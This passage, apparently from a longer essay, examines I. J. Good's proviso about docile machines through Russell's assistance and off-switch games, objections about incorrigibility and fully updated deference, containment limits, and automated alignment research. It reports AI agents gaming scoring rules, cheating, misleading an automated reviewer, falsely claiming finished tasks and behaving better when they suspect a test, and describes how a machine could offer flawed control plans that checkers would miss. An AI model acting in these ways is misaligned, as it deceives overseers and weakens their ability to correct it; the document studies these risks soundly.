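Russell calls the resulting situation an *assistance game*. A person and a machine act in the same world, and both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows what those preferences are. Because the person knows the machine is watching, she has a reason to teach it.

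His simplest example involves a person, Harriet, and a robot, Robbie. Harriet values one paperclip and one staple at amounts that add up to $1, and Robbie has no idea how she divides the dollar between them. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie sees what she made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose Harriet values a paperclip at 45 cents and a staple at 55. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. But if she does that here, Robbie will conclude that she much prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth $49.50. If she makes one of each, her own work is worth only $1.00, but Robbie will make 50 of each, worth $50. She gives up 10 cents from her own work to gain 50 cents from Robbie's. In Russell's solution, she makes one of each whenever she values a paperclip at between 44.6 and 55.4 cents, and Robbie interprets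 her choice accordingly. Robbie can then do what she would want without ever learning her exact values.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, with Russell among the co-authors, apply the same idea to shutdown. A machine is considering a plan whose value to a person is U, compared with a value of 0 if the machine is off. The person knows U, and the machine has only a range of possibilities with a probability for each. It has three options:

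- It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the person. The expected value is the average of U, written E[U].
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell the person its plan and wait. If she is rational, she lets it go ahead when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. She therefore gets U or 0, whichever is larger, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. Waiting is therefore never worse than either of the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the machine gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

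Suppose the machine thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its plan is worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −20:

| What the machine does | Plan is good (0.6) | Plan is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acts at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tells the person and waits | +10 | 0 | +6 |

So the machine tells her and waits. It would do the same even if it expected the plan to turn out well. In Russell's example, Robbie is considering booking an expensive hotel for Harriet, and thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Robbie waits, there is a 40 per cent chance that Harriet will say no, which is worth 0, and a 60 per cent chance that she will say yes, which is worth 30 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 18 on average.

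The result depends on the person's choice being connected with U. If the only thing that might stop the machine while it waited were lightning, it would learn nothing about the plan by waiting, and it would do at least as well to decide at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that treating a person as a random event, like lightning, leads to the kind of indifference that Soares and his co-authors found.

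### People who make mistakes

Now suppose that the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. She approves a good plan with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−20) = 6 − 14e.

If she is wrong one time in ten, waiting is still worth 4.6. Waiting is better than switching off as long as her error rate, e, is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Above that, the machine does better by switching itself off, which is at least safe.

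The dangerous case is a machine that is confident in its plan. If it is certain that U is +10, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth only 10(1 − e), so it loses by deferring to anyone who ever makes a mistake. The machine may stop waiting even if it is less than certain. With the same two possible values and a person who is wrong one time in ten, it does so once it is about 95 per cent sure the plan is good.

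An error rate that ignores the stakes is rather harsh on people, who usually take more care over important decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a formula in which the person approves a plan with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable person. If β is 5, she wrongly blocks the good plan about 12 per cent of the time but wrongly approves the bad one only about 2 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.1. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) objects that such formulas are usually unrealistic, and works out what the machine will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. Its choice turns out to depend on just five statistics.

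Sometimes a machine shouldn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. An ultraintelligent machine, which by definition judges plans better than people do, might see every adult much like that toddler. If it thinks people often misjudge its plans, it will defer to them less.

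A person's ignorance, like her errors, can give the machine a reason not to defer. Suppose she knows only that plans of this kind are worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. She can't tell which value this plan has, so she sensibly blocks it. If the machine has run a test and knows that the plan is worth +10, waiting gets it 0 and acting gets it 10. It would be willing to wait if it could show her the test result and she could check it, but some results may be too difficult for any person to check. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies games in which the players don't see everything.

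*Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine playing an assistance game will shut down when it should, given four conditions. Two of these are that people never request a shutdown when it isn't needed and that the machine knows what they have observed. Real operators would sometimes request a shutdown out of excessive caution, and nobody would want to discourage them.

### Docility and deference compared

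Docility in Good's sense is a trait that somebody has to train into the machine, and it could fade with disuse. In Russell's scheme, the machine defers because it works out that deferring is the best way to serve people. Making it more intelligent doesn't change that conclusion, as long as its aim stays the same and people still know something that it doesn't.

But Russell's machine, unlike a docile one, would not obey an operator when it was sure that he was wrong. Russell's scheme is therefore weakest when people and the machine firmly disagree, which is when people are most likely to want to switch the machine off. Russell would probably answer that blind obedience is dangerous too, since an operator can give a disastrous order.

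Russell also changes what a reward means to the machine. If a machine's goal is the reward itself, he expects it eventually to find a way to control the people who give rewards. In an assistance game, a reward is only evidence of how well the machine is doing, so taking control of the rewards would deprive the machine of that evidence. If designers could get a machine to treat rewards this way, they would remove a serious weakness in Good's method of training.

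The machine's successors also have to defer. Russell suggests that Robbie Mark I would have a reason to give Robbie Mark II the same aim and the same uncertainty, because it wants Harriet to be satisfied in future. "So perhaps explosions are safe after all", he writes, but he isn't sure, because Mark I can't easily predict a machine more advanced than itself, and nobody has a clear mathematical definition of what it means for a real machine to have a purpose. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, seems to have the purpose of winning, but when it calculates that a perfect opponent would beat it, it plays more or less at random and doesn't set a trap.

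This is a problem for the first machine as well as its successors. Russell's principles describe what a machine should aim at, but not how to train a large neural network, the kind of machine Good had in mind, so that it actually has that aim.

Russell's machine would serve everyone's preferences, and he provisionally suggests counting everyone equally. An operator who pressed the off switch would then give evidence about only one person's preferences. If the machine were halfway through delivering medicine to a city, it might decide that everyone else's preferences outweighed the operator's. Good's docile machine might stop, which would be worse for the city but would leave the operator in control.

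### If the designers leave something out

Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the argument for deference fails if the designers wrongly specify what the machine believes people might want. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the technical name for assistance games.) He describes cases in which such errors remove the machine's reason to obey a shutdown command.

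A change to the earlier example shows how this might happen. The plan is really worth either +10 or −20, but suppose the −20 comes from a kind of harm that the designers forgot to include. The machine thinks the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and +2 with probability 0.4, so it sees no chance of harm. Acting at once is worth 6.8 and waiting is worth 6.8(1 − e), so the machine acts unless people are perfect. If somebody does press the switch, the machine can only conclude that she has made a mistake, and it will think people less reliable the more often they try to stop it.

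Russell gives two examples of this danger. If Robbie is certain that Harriet values paperclips at between 25 and 75 cents, and she really values them at 12 cents, Robbie will become more and more confident that she values them at 25. A machine managing the climate might turn the sky orange to get slightly better rainfall, because nobody had listed the colour of the sky among the things people care about. His remedy is for the machine never to rule out any logically possible preference. When people's choices make no sense to the machine, it should suspect that they care about something it hasn't thought of.

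This instruction is right and would help in the example. A machine that allowed for unknown kinds of harm would treat someone rushing to the switch as a sign of such harm. But Russell admits he knew of no working machine of this kind. His remedy also requires the designers to get the machine's whole initial set of beliefs roughly right. Carey wants a machine that obeys shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified part of the program works correctly, though he finds problems with simple ways of building that too. His demand seems reasonable, since people want an off switch mainly for mistakes they didn't foresee.

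### When the machine has nothing left to learn

Yudkowsky's objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference, applies even if the designers leave nothing out. The machine defers because people know something that it doesn't. But it could learn this by studying them, and once it has learned everything it can, it has no reason to keep deferring.

Even while it is unsure what people want, the machine may not wait for them to decide. In the example, deferring to a person who errs with probability e is worth 6 − 14e. Suppose the machine can study her closely enough to learn the true value of U, but doing so reduces the payoff by 1. It then carries out the plan if it is good and drops it if it is bad, which is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. This is better than deferring if she is wrong more than about 7 per cent of the time. The machine would also have a reason to stop her from switching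 it off before it finishes studying her.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute between Yudkowsky's institute and Russell's research centre at Berkeley, describes a hypothetical machine that tries to satisfy people's preferences and decides to fill the universe with paperclips in their favourite colour. Because it isn't sure which colour that is, it would have a reason to consult people, but only about the colour. Uncertainty therefore helps people only if it covers the right question.

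Russell says that Robbie will eventually stop deferring, which may be harmless or harmful. It is harmless if Robbie's initial beliefs gave some probability to Harriet's true preferences, because Robbie then becomes more accurate as it becomes more certain, until it always does what she would have wanted and she never wants to switch it off. It is harmful if those initial beliefs ruled out her true preferences, because Robbie then becomes certain of something false.

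Russell's reply works if the machine really knows what people want and does it. People would then lose little if they could no longer use the switch, apart from whatever value they put on being in charge. Such a machine would also have a reason to keep listening. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it might know a person's preferences perfectly but not know something she knows about the world, such as that a bridge on its route has collapsed.

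The harmful case is harder to answer, and here Yudkowsky's objection reinforces Carey's. Once a machine's beliefs have settled, it will be confident and stop deferring, whether those beliefs are right or wrong. People need the switch only if the beliefs are wrong, and they may not be able to tell whether they are. Uncertainty could still give them time, because a machine that learns slowly will defer for longer, but they would have to find the error before the machine became too confident to let them correct it.

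### Assistance games in practice

Developers usually train a chatbot by learning a reward function from people's feedback and then training the system to maximise it. In an assistance game, the person is instead another player in the same world. For years researchers could solve only very small assistance games, because the machine has to keep track of everything the person might want. *AssistanceZero* (2025) introduces a learning algorithm that handles far more possible goals than earlier work did, and tests it on building tasks in the video game Minecraft. Assistants trained this way outperformed those trained by other methods, both in simulation and with real people.

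These results make Russell's proposal more practical, but they are about how helpful the assistants were. A good building assistant may defer to people about where to put a wall without having any particular tendency to allow or resist being switched off.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly and learn as they go. It gives efficient methods that let the two get, in the long run, at least about 63 per cent of the reward that the best joint strategy would have produced. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee more, unless a widely held assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly is false. So even when a person and a machine want exactly the same thing, a guarantee that the machine will help may fall well short of guaranteeing the best possible result. The methods also include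 instructions for the person, which real people may not follow.

Russell has continued to defend the idea, arguing in his essay *If We Succeed* that uncertainty about the objective makes machines "more robust, controllable, and deferential". But he doesn't want companies to press ahead in the hope that it will work. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably.

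## Whether a machine can be relied on to say how to control it

Russell wants to give a machine a reason to listen to people, but Good's proviso also requires people to rely on the machine's advice about how to keep it under control. They need this advice most when they don't yet know whether they can trust the machine. AI companies now face a similar problem, because they expect AI systems to do much of the research on making later systems safe.

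### Asking the machine

Good mentioned only the telling, but a usable procedure would have four steps:

1. People ask the machine how to keep it under control.
2. The machine gives them a plan.
3. People check the plan.
4. They apply it.

If people don't check the machine's plan for controlling it, they have to rely on the machine's honesty. When they don't know whether it is docile, they badly need a plan but have no reason to believe this one. They could believe the plan if they already knew the machine was docile, but then they would hardly need it yet. An employer who lets applicants write their own references has the same problem, because dishonest applicants will praise themselves at least as warmly as honest ones.

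A plan from a docile machine can still be useful. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight can sensibly give a friend his car keys now. Similarly, a machine that is docile today could tell people how to control it later, when it may have changed, or how to control the machines it will design. But people would have to know that it was docile when they asked, and a machine planning what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn would look just as docile.

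Checking a machine's plan for controlling it avoids circular reasoning if people can judge the plan without trusting the machine. If a stranger tells you the combination of a locked safe, his honesty doesn't matter, because you can try it. The obvious way to test a plan for controlling an ultraintelligent machine is to rely on it, and people might not survive if it failed.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. Most real judgements mix the two. In his example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob doesn't seem capable of inventing it. If Bob were superintelligent, he could invent it easily, so the same story would be much weaker evidence. Likewise, looking sound is weaker evidence that a plan is sound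 if the plan comes from a machine that could make almost any plan look sound.

### How much a check helps

An invented example shows how much people gain by checking. Suppose a machine is docile with probability 0.8. If it is docile, it gives a sound plan, and if it isn't, it gives a flawed one. The people who check the plan wrongly reject 10 per cent of sound plans and catch a share d of flawed ones. They accept a sound plan with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and a flawed one with probability 0.2 × (1 − d), so the chance that an accepted plan is sound is

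0.72 / (0.72 + 0.2(1 − d)).

| Share of flawed plans caught (d) | Chance that an accepted plan is sound |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 |

Checkers who catch nine flawed plans in ten cut the risk from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent. Checkers who catch none leave people slightly worse off than if they had accepted the plan unread, because they reject only sound plans. Checking helps only when checkers reject a larger share of flawed plans than of sound ones.

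A lot also depends on what people do after a rejection. If they keep asking for another plan until one passes, a machine that keeps offering flawed plans will eventget one accepted, even if d is 0.9 and each plan has only an independent one-in-ten chance of passing. The chance that the accepted plan is sound is then back to 80 per cent, the same as with no check. People should treat a rejection as evidence about the machine. With d at 0.9, a single rejected plan lowers the chance that the machine is docile from 80 per cent to about 31 per cent (0.08 / 0.26), which is a good reason to stop asking it.

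The share of flawed plans that people catch also depends on who writes them. Suppose a machine that isn't docile can think of twenty flawed plans and predict the checkers' verdict on each. If the checkers have a 90 per cent chance of catching each plan, independently of the others, they have only about a 12 per cent chance of catching all twenty. The machine will offer a plan they would miss if there is one, so d is about 0.12 rather than 0.9, and an accepted plan is sound only about 80 per cent of the time. People who are good at catching ordinary mistakes might therefore gain almost nothing by checking the work of an adviser that can predict what they will miss.

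### Whether there is an answer to give

Even an honest machine can't supply a method of control if none exists. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that none does. They call a machine *containable* if some strategy stops it from acting whenever its program would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Their argument rests on the halting problem. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can work out, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever. The argument goes like this:

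1. Suppose somebody has a perfect checker, which always works out correctly whether running a given program on a given input will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input. Write a second program that runs T on that input in isolation and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The second program harms people if T finishes, and otherwise it doesn't.
4. So the perfect checker, applied to the second program, would reveal whether T finishes.
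5. No procedure can reveal this for every program and input, so the perfect checker can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as input. They conclude that nobody can compute whether to let it act. The caption of a cartoon in their paper describes an AI so powerful that nobody can build a better one to check it, so "we'll just have to take its word for it!" People who relied on Good's proviso without checking the machine's plan would be in much the same position.

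The proof is correct, but it rules out only a checker that handles every program, always reaches a verdict and is never wrong. People can manage with a more cautious checker that blocks every program it can't prove safe. It would block some harmless programs, but it wouldn't need to determine whether any given program is dangerous.

A limit on programs in general doesn't rule out controlling a particular one. No method can determine for every program whether it will halt, but anyone can see that a program which prints one word and stops will finish. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people can't fully control advanced AI, but he accepts that they can verify a program that plays noughts and crosses. He also quotes Yudkowsky's reply to claims that friendly AI is impossible. Yudkowsky wrote that such a claim covers every possible design for a mind, so a single counterexample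 would refute it. He wasn't replying to the halting argument, but his point applies to it.

Alfonseca and colleagues answer that engineers can verify only very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics and poverty can't be so simple. This is a reasonable worry, and their proof gives it some support, because it involves a single harmful program that nobody can predict for every input. But designers choose what to build, and a machine that can run any program needn't do harm whenever a calculation ends.

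Limiting the time a machine has to act would also help in principle. Running a program for an hour shows whether it finishes within an hour, even though no general method can tell whether any given program will *ever* finish. But safely testing a machine that acts on the world would require a good enough copy of the world, which is probably a greater obstacle than the halting problem.

Alfonseca and colleagues admit that people use phones every day without any proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war, but they doubt that such confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. Yampolskiy goes further and says that only complete safety is enough when everyone's survival is at stake. But a machine with a 0.1 per cent chance of escaping control is far better than one with a 50 per cent chance, even if both risks are too high. Yampolskiy is right, though, that nobody has shown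 that control is possible.

The halting argument means that even an ultraintelligent machine that met Good's proviso couldn't give people a perfect test for every machine that might come after it. It could still describe a restricted way of building successors whose behaviour people can predict, and advise them to build no others.

### Starting with weaker machines

Good wanted to ask an ultraintelligent machine how to control it. AI researchers now hope to get help much earlier, from systems no cleverer than themselves. This is called *automated alignment research*, the use of AI systems to find methods for making AI systems safe. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether language models could "be used to help align themselves", which is close to what Good had in mind.

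Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe how such a programme might work, although they doubt it will. People first make sure a modest system, Agent 0, is not covertly pursuing aims of its own. Agent 0 then helps them align and assess a slightly more capable Agent 1, which helps with Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence.

This improves on Good's procedure because people ask an earlier machine, which they have already assessed, about a new one that is only slightly more capable, rather than relying on what the new machine says about itself. But a bad Agent 0 could compromise every later agent, and people have to judge Agent 0 without help from an earlier one.

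The main argument for trying this is speed. Carlsmith expects that if AI systems work on making AI more capable while "slow, scarce humans" work on making it safe, people will run out of time unless somebody holds capabilities back considerably. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, AI companies have in effect admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI once it can improve itself. Companies that want to build such systems anyway have an interest in believing that the handover will work.

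Carlsmith's goal is an AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Following the AI researcher Jan Leike, he calls this an "alignment MVP", after the business term "minimum viable product". He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and probably much easier. So if people could build a safe superintelligence on their own, they could also build this more modest system. If they couldn't, they might still be able to build the modest system and then use its help to make a superintelligence safe.

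It also makes checking easier. An ultraintelligent machine's plan might be far beyond the people who read it, but experts regularly check each other's work, and checking is often easier than inventing. A sudoku that takes half an hour to solve takes a minute to check, and the checker doesn't need to trust whoever filled it in.

Alignment research isn't all like a sudoku, however. Carlsmith divides research by how people can check it:

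- Sometimes they only have to see whether a number has improved, such as how often a model gives in to a user's mistaken opinion.
- In ordinary science, they can run experiments and see whether predictions come true, or check the mathematics.
- In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they can only think about the work and argue.

He is fairly optimistic about automating the kinds of alignment research that people can check by measurement or experiment. He is more worried about conceptual work, such as deciding whether a large body of evidence shows that a new system is safe. He proposes first using automated experiments to improve the methods of checking. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory well, reach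 the same results with the system's help. If a method of checking works there, it might work in alignment too.

Carlsmith anticipates the charge of circularity. He says people don't need to do a lot of physics to build an AI that can do physics, so they may not need to do a lot of conceptual alignment research to build an AI that can do that. This is a good answer to doubts about the machine's ability, but people would still need to know when to believe the result. Physicists can eventually test a new theory by experiment, whereas a plan for controlling an ultraintelligent machine can't be fully tested without such a machine.

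### Yudkowsky's case against

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of the ways advanced AI could kill everyone, Yudkowsky says that none of the difficulties of controlling it would be impossible for human science with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He worries about the "first critical try", when methods tested only on weaker systems have to work on one that could kill people.

He also argues that people could not fully check any plan powerful enough to save the world. A plan from a very capable machine would be useful because it relied on things people didn't know, and they couldn't check those parts. Its consequences would also depend on a world too complicated for anyone to predict them just by reading the plan.

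If Yudkowsky is right, no AI will be both capable enough to solve the problem and safe enough to ask. The sudoku example doesn't help, because a sudoku has definite rules and nobody has equally definite rules for a good plan of control.

Carlsmith thinks there will probably be a useful period when somebody has a machine able to do alignment research and nobody has yet lost control of one. An AI that could take control from people would probably also be capable of alignment research at the level of the best human experts. He adds that an escaped AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself, presumably so that the machines it built served its aims. But this argument shows only that the machine could do the research. A machine that aimed to control its successors would have a reason to find a good method and also a reason to give people a worse one.

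People could also accept a thousand small results, each of which they can test, instead of a single enormous plan. This seems to be the best reply to Yudkowsky's point about checking, but it works only if people can tell what the results add up to.

Making a system safer may also be harder to automate than making it more capable. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out that nobody can run the full experiment of releasing a misaligned superintelligence and correcting it after the catastrophe. When an idea for making a system more capable fails, developers have usually wasted a training run and can try something else. So even if machines are equally good at both kinds of research, the safety work may fall behind.

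### Honest advisers can be wrong

In the invented example, a docile machine always gave a sound plan. If the problem is hard enough that its plans are sound only 80 per cent of the time, the chance of a sound plan before anyone checks it falls to 64 per cent. If the checkers catch half of the flawed plans, the chance that an accepted plan is sound is 76 per cent, down from 88 per cent.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, think that honest mistakes by AI systems could cause a disaster even without deliberate sabotage. They say people might receive a convincing assessment that a new system is safe, release it and discover too late that the assessment was wrong.

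Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' mistakes to be harder for people to spot than human mistakes. Developers train the systems to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones that people don't notice. Some will be ones that no human researcher would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for hidden aims and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. An AI system can also produce far more research than people have time to read carefully.

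Part of their argument concerns combining the results of several studies. Suppose people think there is a 50 per cent chance that a new system has dangerous hidden aims. Ten studies then find nothing wrong, and each study is twice as likely to find nothing if the system is safe as if it is dangerous. If the studies are independent, the odds in favour of safety become 2¹⁰ to 1, or about a thousand to one, so the chance of danger is about 0.1 per cent.

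Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that all ten studies rest on one assumption about how such systems work, and that this assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false. If it is false, the studies are worthless and the chance of danger is still 50 per cent. The overall chance of danger is therefore about 5 per cent, some fifty times higher than it seemed, even though nobody made a mistake in any of the studies. Copies of the same AI system are especially likely to share assumptions because they have had the same training.

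People relying on Good's proviso might ask a docile machine for a plan to control it, and then ask it, or a copy of it, to check the plan. The second opinion would add hardly any evidence that the plan works.

Bowkis and colleagues consider two remedies. Developers could train systems on tasks that people can judge and hope that the systems also perform well on tasks that people can't. Or people could divide a hard judgement into easier ones, for instance by having two AI systems debate a claim until the outcome depends on a point that a person can settle. But somebody would still have to combine the smaller judgements, and existing methods don't deal well with judgements that may all be wrong for the same reason. Although neither difficulty seems to prove that automated research must fail, they do mean that a docile adviser isn't enough.

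### A weak teacher and a strong pupil

People who supervised Good's machine would be training a pupil cleverer than themselves. Researchers at Anthropic have studied this situation on a small scale, with a weak language model as the teacher and a stronger one as the pupil. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked teams of AI agents to find the best way to train the pupil using only the teacher's judgements. The teacher had about half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and the pupil about four billion. In the main task, the models chose the better of two chat replies.

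The score was the share of the gap that the pupil closed:

(pupil's result − teacher's result) / (result with correct labels − teacher's result).

If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, and the pupil would be right 80 per cent of the time after training on correct labels, a pupil that reaches 75 per cent has closed three-quarters of the gap and scores 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

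With the right method, a strong model can learn from a weak teacher's judgements without copying most of the teacher's mistakes, so it can become more accurate than the judgements it learned from. The model's own knowledge helps it tell which of those judgements to believe.

But the agents had help that Good's instructor wouldn't have. They could submit as many attempts as they liked, and the experimenters scored each one against correct answers they already had. With an ultraintelligent machine, nobody would have the correct answers. The experiment therefore shows that machines can find a good way to learn from a weak teacher when somebody else can mark the results.

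The methods didn't always transfer either. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on mathematics and computer code, and one failed on code. When they tried one of the agents' best methods with a much larger Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4, scores improved by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they hadn't drawn out enough of the larger model's knowledge.

The agents also raised their scores in ways that defeated the purpose of the exercise. In the mathematics task, for instance, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it did not need the teacher. The researchers had not predicted these shortcuts, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Such an agent is docile only in a weak sense, because it follows the scoring rule but ignores what the researchers wanted.

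### Automated researchers and human researchers

In a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of AI agents ten faults to correct in small language models. People already know how to measure these faults, which include deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs and helping with harmful requests. An earlier version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title is better because it drops "reliably" and limits the claim to faults that researchers understand well.

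Each team consisted of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one graphics processor and saw the score. They repeated this for up to 48 hours. The score combined three to five tests so that a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities and kept one more safety test hidden from the agents.

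On all ten faults, the agents' top method improved the model's result on the hidden test. Methods chosen partly by that test also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They usually reduced the fault in longer simulated conversations too, even though nobody had used those conversations to choose the methods.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers received $150.

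Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The human researchers couldn't test an idea and improve it, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The researchers may also not have been the strongest in the field. More surprisingly, the agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

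The part of the study closest to the plan for Agents 0, 1 and 2 used a weaker model to improve a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on a combined test of the ten faults to 65 per cent. The version Anthropic released scored 72 per cent.

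So a machine can already help to correct a more capable one, though the difference in ability here was very small. On an index that combines many tests, Sonnet 5 scored 156 and Opus 4.8 scored 158. People had also chosen the faults and given the agents a score to improve. The agents didn't have to decide what safe behaviour is or whether a model was safe enough to release. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to check, and nobody has a test that scores whether a machine truthfully tells people how to control it. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

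The study also gives some direct evidence about whether the advisers could be trusted. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope that chance would give it a better score. In eight, an agent tried to mislead an automated reviewer about what it was doing. None of the methods the study reported as its best came from cheating.

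The rate of 2.4 per cent includes only detected cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed each case, and the agents ran on the same model, so it may have shared their blind spots. Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, but that an agent more determined to get a high score might. The rate can also be much higher in other conditions. Bowkis and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. This is worrying for Good's proviso, because people might ask a machine for a method of control that doesn't exist.

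### Good behaviour in tests

Evidence that a system is docile usually comes from tests, and current systems sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported an attempt to train two OpenAI models not to act covertly, for instance by hiding information from the people they work for. Across varied tests, the rate of covert actions by one model, o3, fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions less common.

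The training probably made the models better behaved, but some of the improvement may disappear when a model thinks that nobody is testing it. A model could behave this way without a long-term plan to deceive anyone, just as many drivers slow down for a speed camera simply to avoid a fine. Even so, a good test result is weaker evidence than it looks for someone deciding whether to believe a machine's advice about control.

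Sometimes a system behaves badly even in a test. Bowkis and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that its model GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29 per cent of samples. The testers could recognise these claims as false because they knew the tasks were impossible. A system that misreports its own work is a doubtful source of advice on how to control it.

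## How far the proviso anticipated the control and alignment problems

Good wrote the proviso about sixty years before researchers could test whether one AI system would help to correct another. Whether he foresaw the control and alignment problems depends on what counts as foreseeing them. In the proviso, he recognized that the machine might not be docile enough, but he didn't examine whether it would be or explain how to make it so.

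### Six tests

To have anticipated both problems fully, a writer would have to:

- see that people may fail to control the machine;
- treat the machine's aims as something for people to design;
- see that the aim people state may differ from the one they intend;
- see that the machine may resist correction or mislead people;
- say that people must settle the matter in advance;
- propose work on it.

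The points about aims concern the alignment problem, and those about failure and resistance concern the control problem. The points about preparation and research are relevant to both, because they show whether the writer thinks people need to work on these problems.

| Does Good ... | In the 1965 sentence alone | In his writings to 1965 together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| see that control may fail? | By implication | Yes |
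| treat the machine's aims as something to design? | No | Yes, in 1959 and 1962 |
| see that a stated aim may differ from the intended one? | No | No |
| see that a machine may resist or mislead? | Resist, by implication | Resist, but not mislead |
| say that people must settle the matter in advance? | No | Partly, in 1959 |
| propose work on it? | No | Barely |

Good's proviso anticipated the control and alignment problems poorly for a sentence that people quote so often. The word "provided" implies that the condition might not hold, and "docile enough" implies that a machine might be too unruly to explain how to control it. Good doesn't mention the machine's aims there, and docility, a readiness to take direction, isn't quite an aim. He also doesn't ask people to prepare, and if anything suggests that they would build the machine first and then learn from it how to control it.

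Good anticipated much more of these problems if his other writings are counted, mainly because of his 1959 lecture, in which he wanted people to give machines the aim of serving human beings and mentioned extermination as a possible outcome. He also suggested a line of research that would slow the transition down, which counts as a little preparation and work on the problems. The resisting machine he described is a selfish one that won't design its own replacement, and he treated this only as an obstacle to progress. Good says his 1965 paper contains suggestions for new research throughout, but these are about brains, memory and meaning, not control.

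Good did not recognise in any of these texts that a machine might faithfully pursue a badly stated aim. Science fiction writers already had. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), machines with a directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm" interfere in every part of life and lobotomise people who resist. Their directive includes both the service that Good asked for in 1959 and the obedience he asked for in 1965. Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, included the story in his 2012 timeline of early ideas. It is unclear whether Good knew the story, though he recommended taking science fiction seriously.

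By 1970 Good had described a machine that escapes control and had called for work on safeguards. If the table ran to 1970, the only clear "no" left in the last column would be the one about stated and intended aims.

### Turing on the radio in 1951

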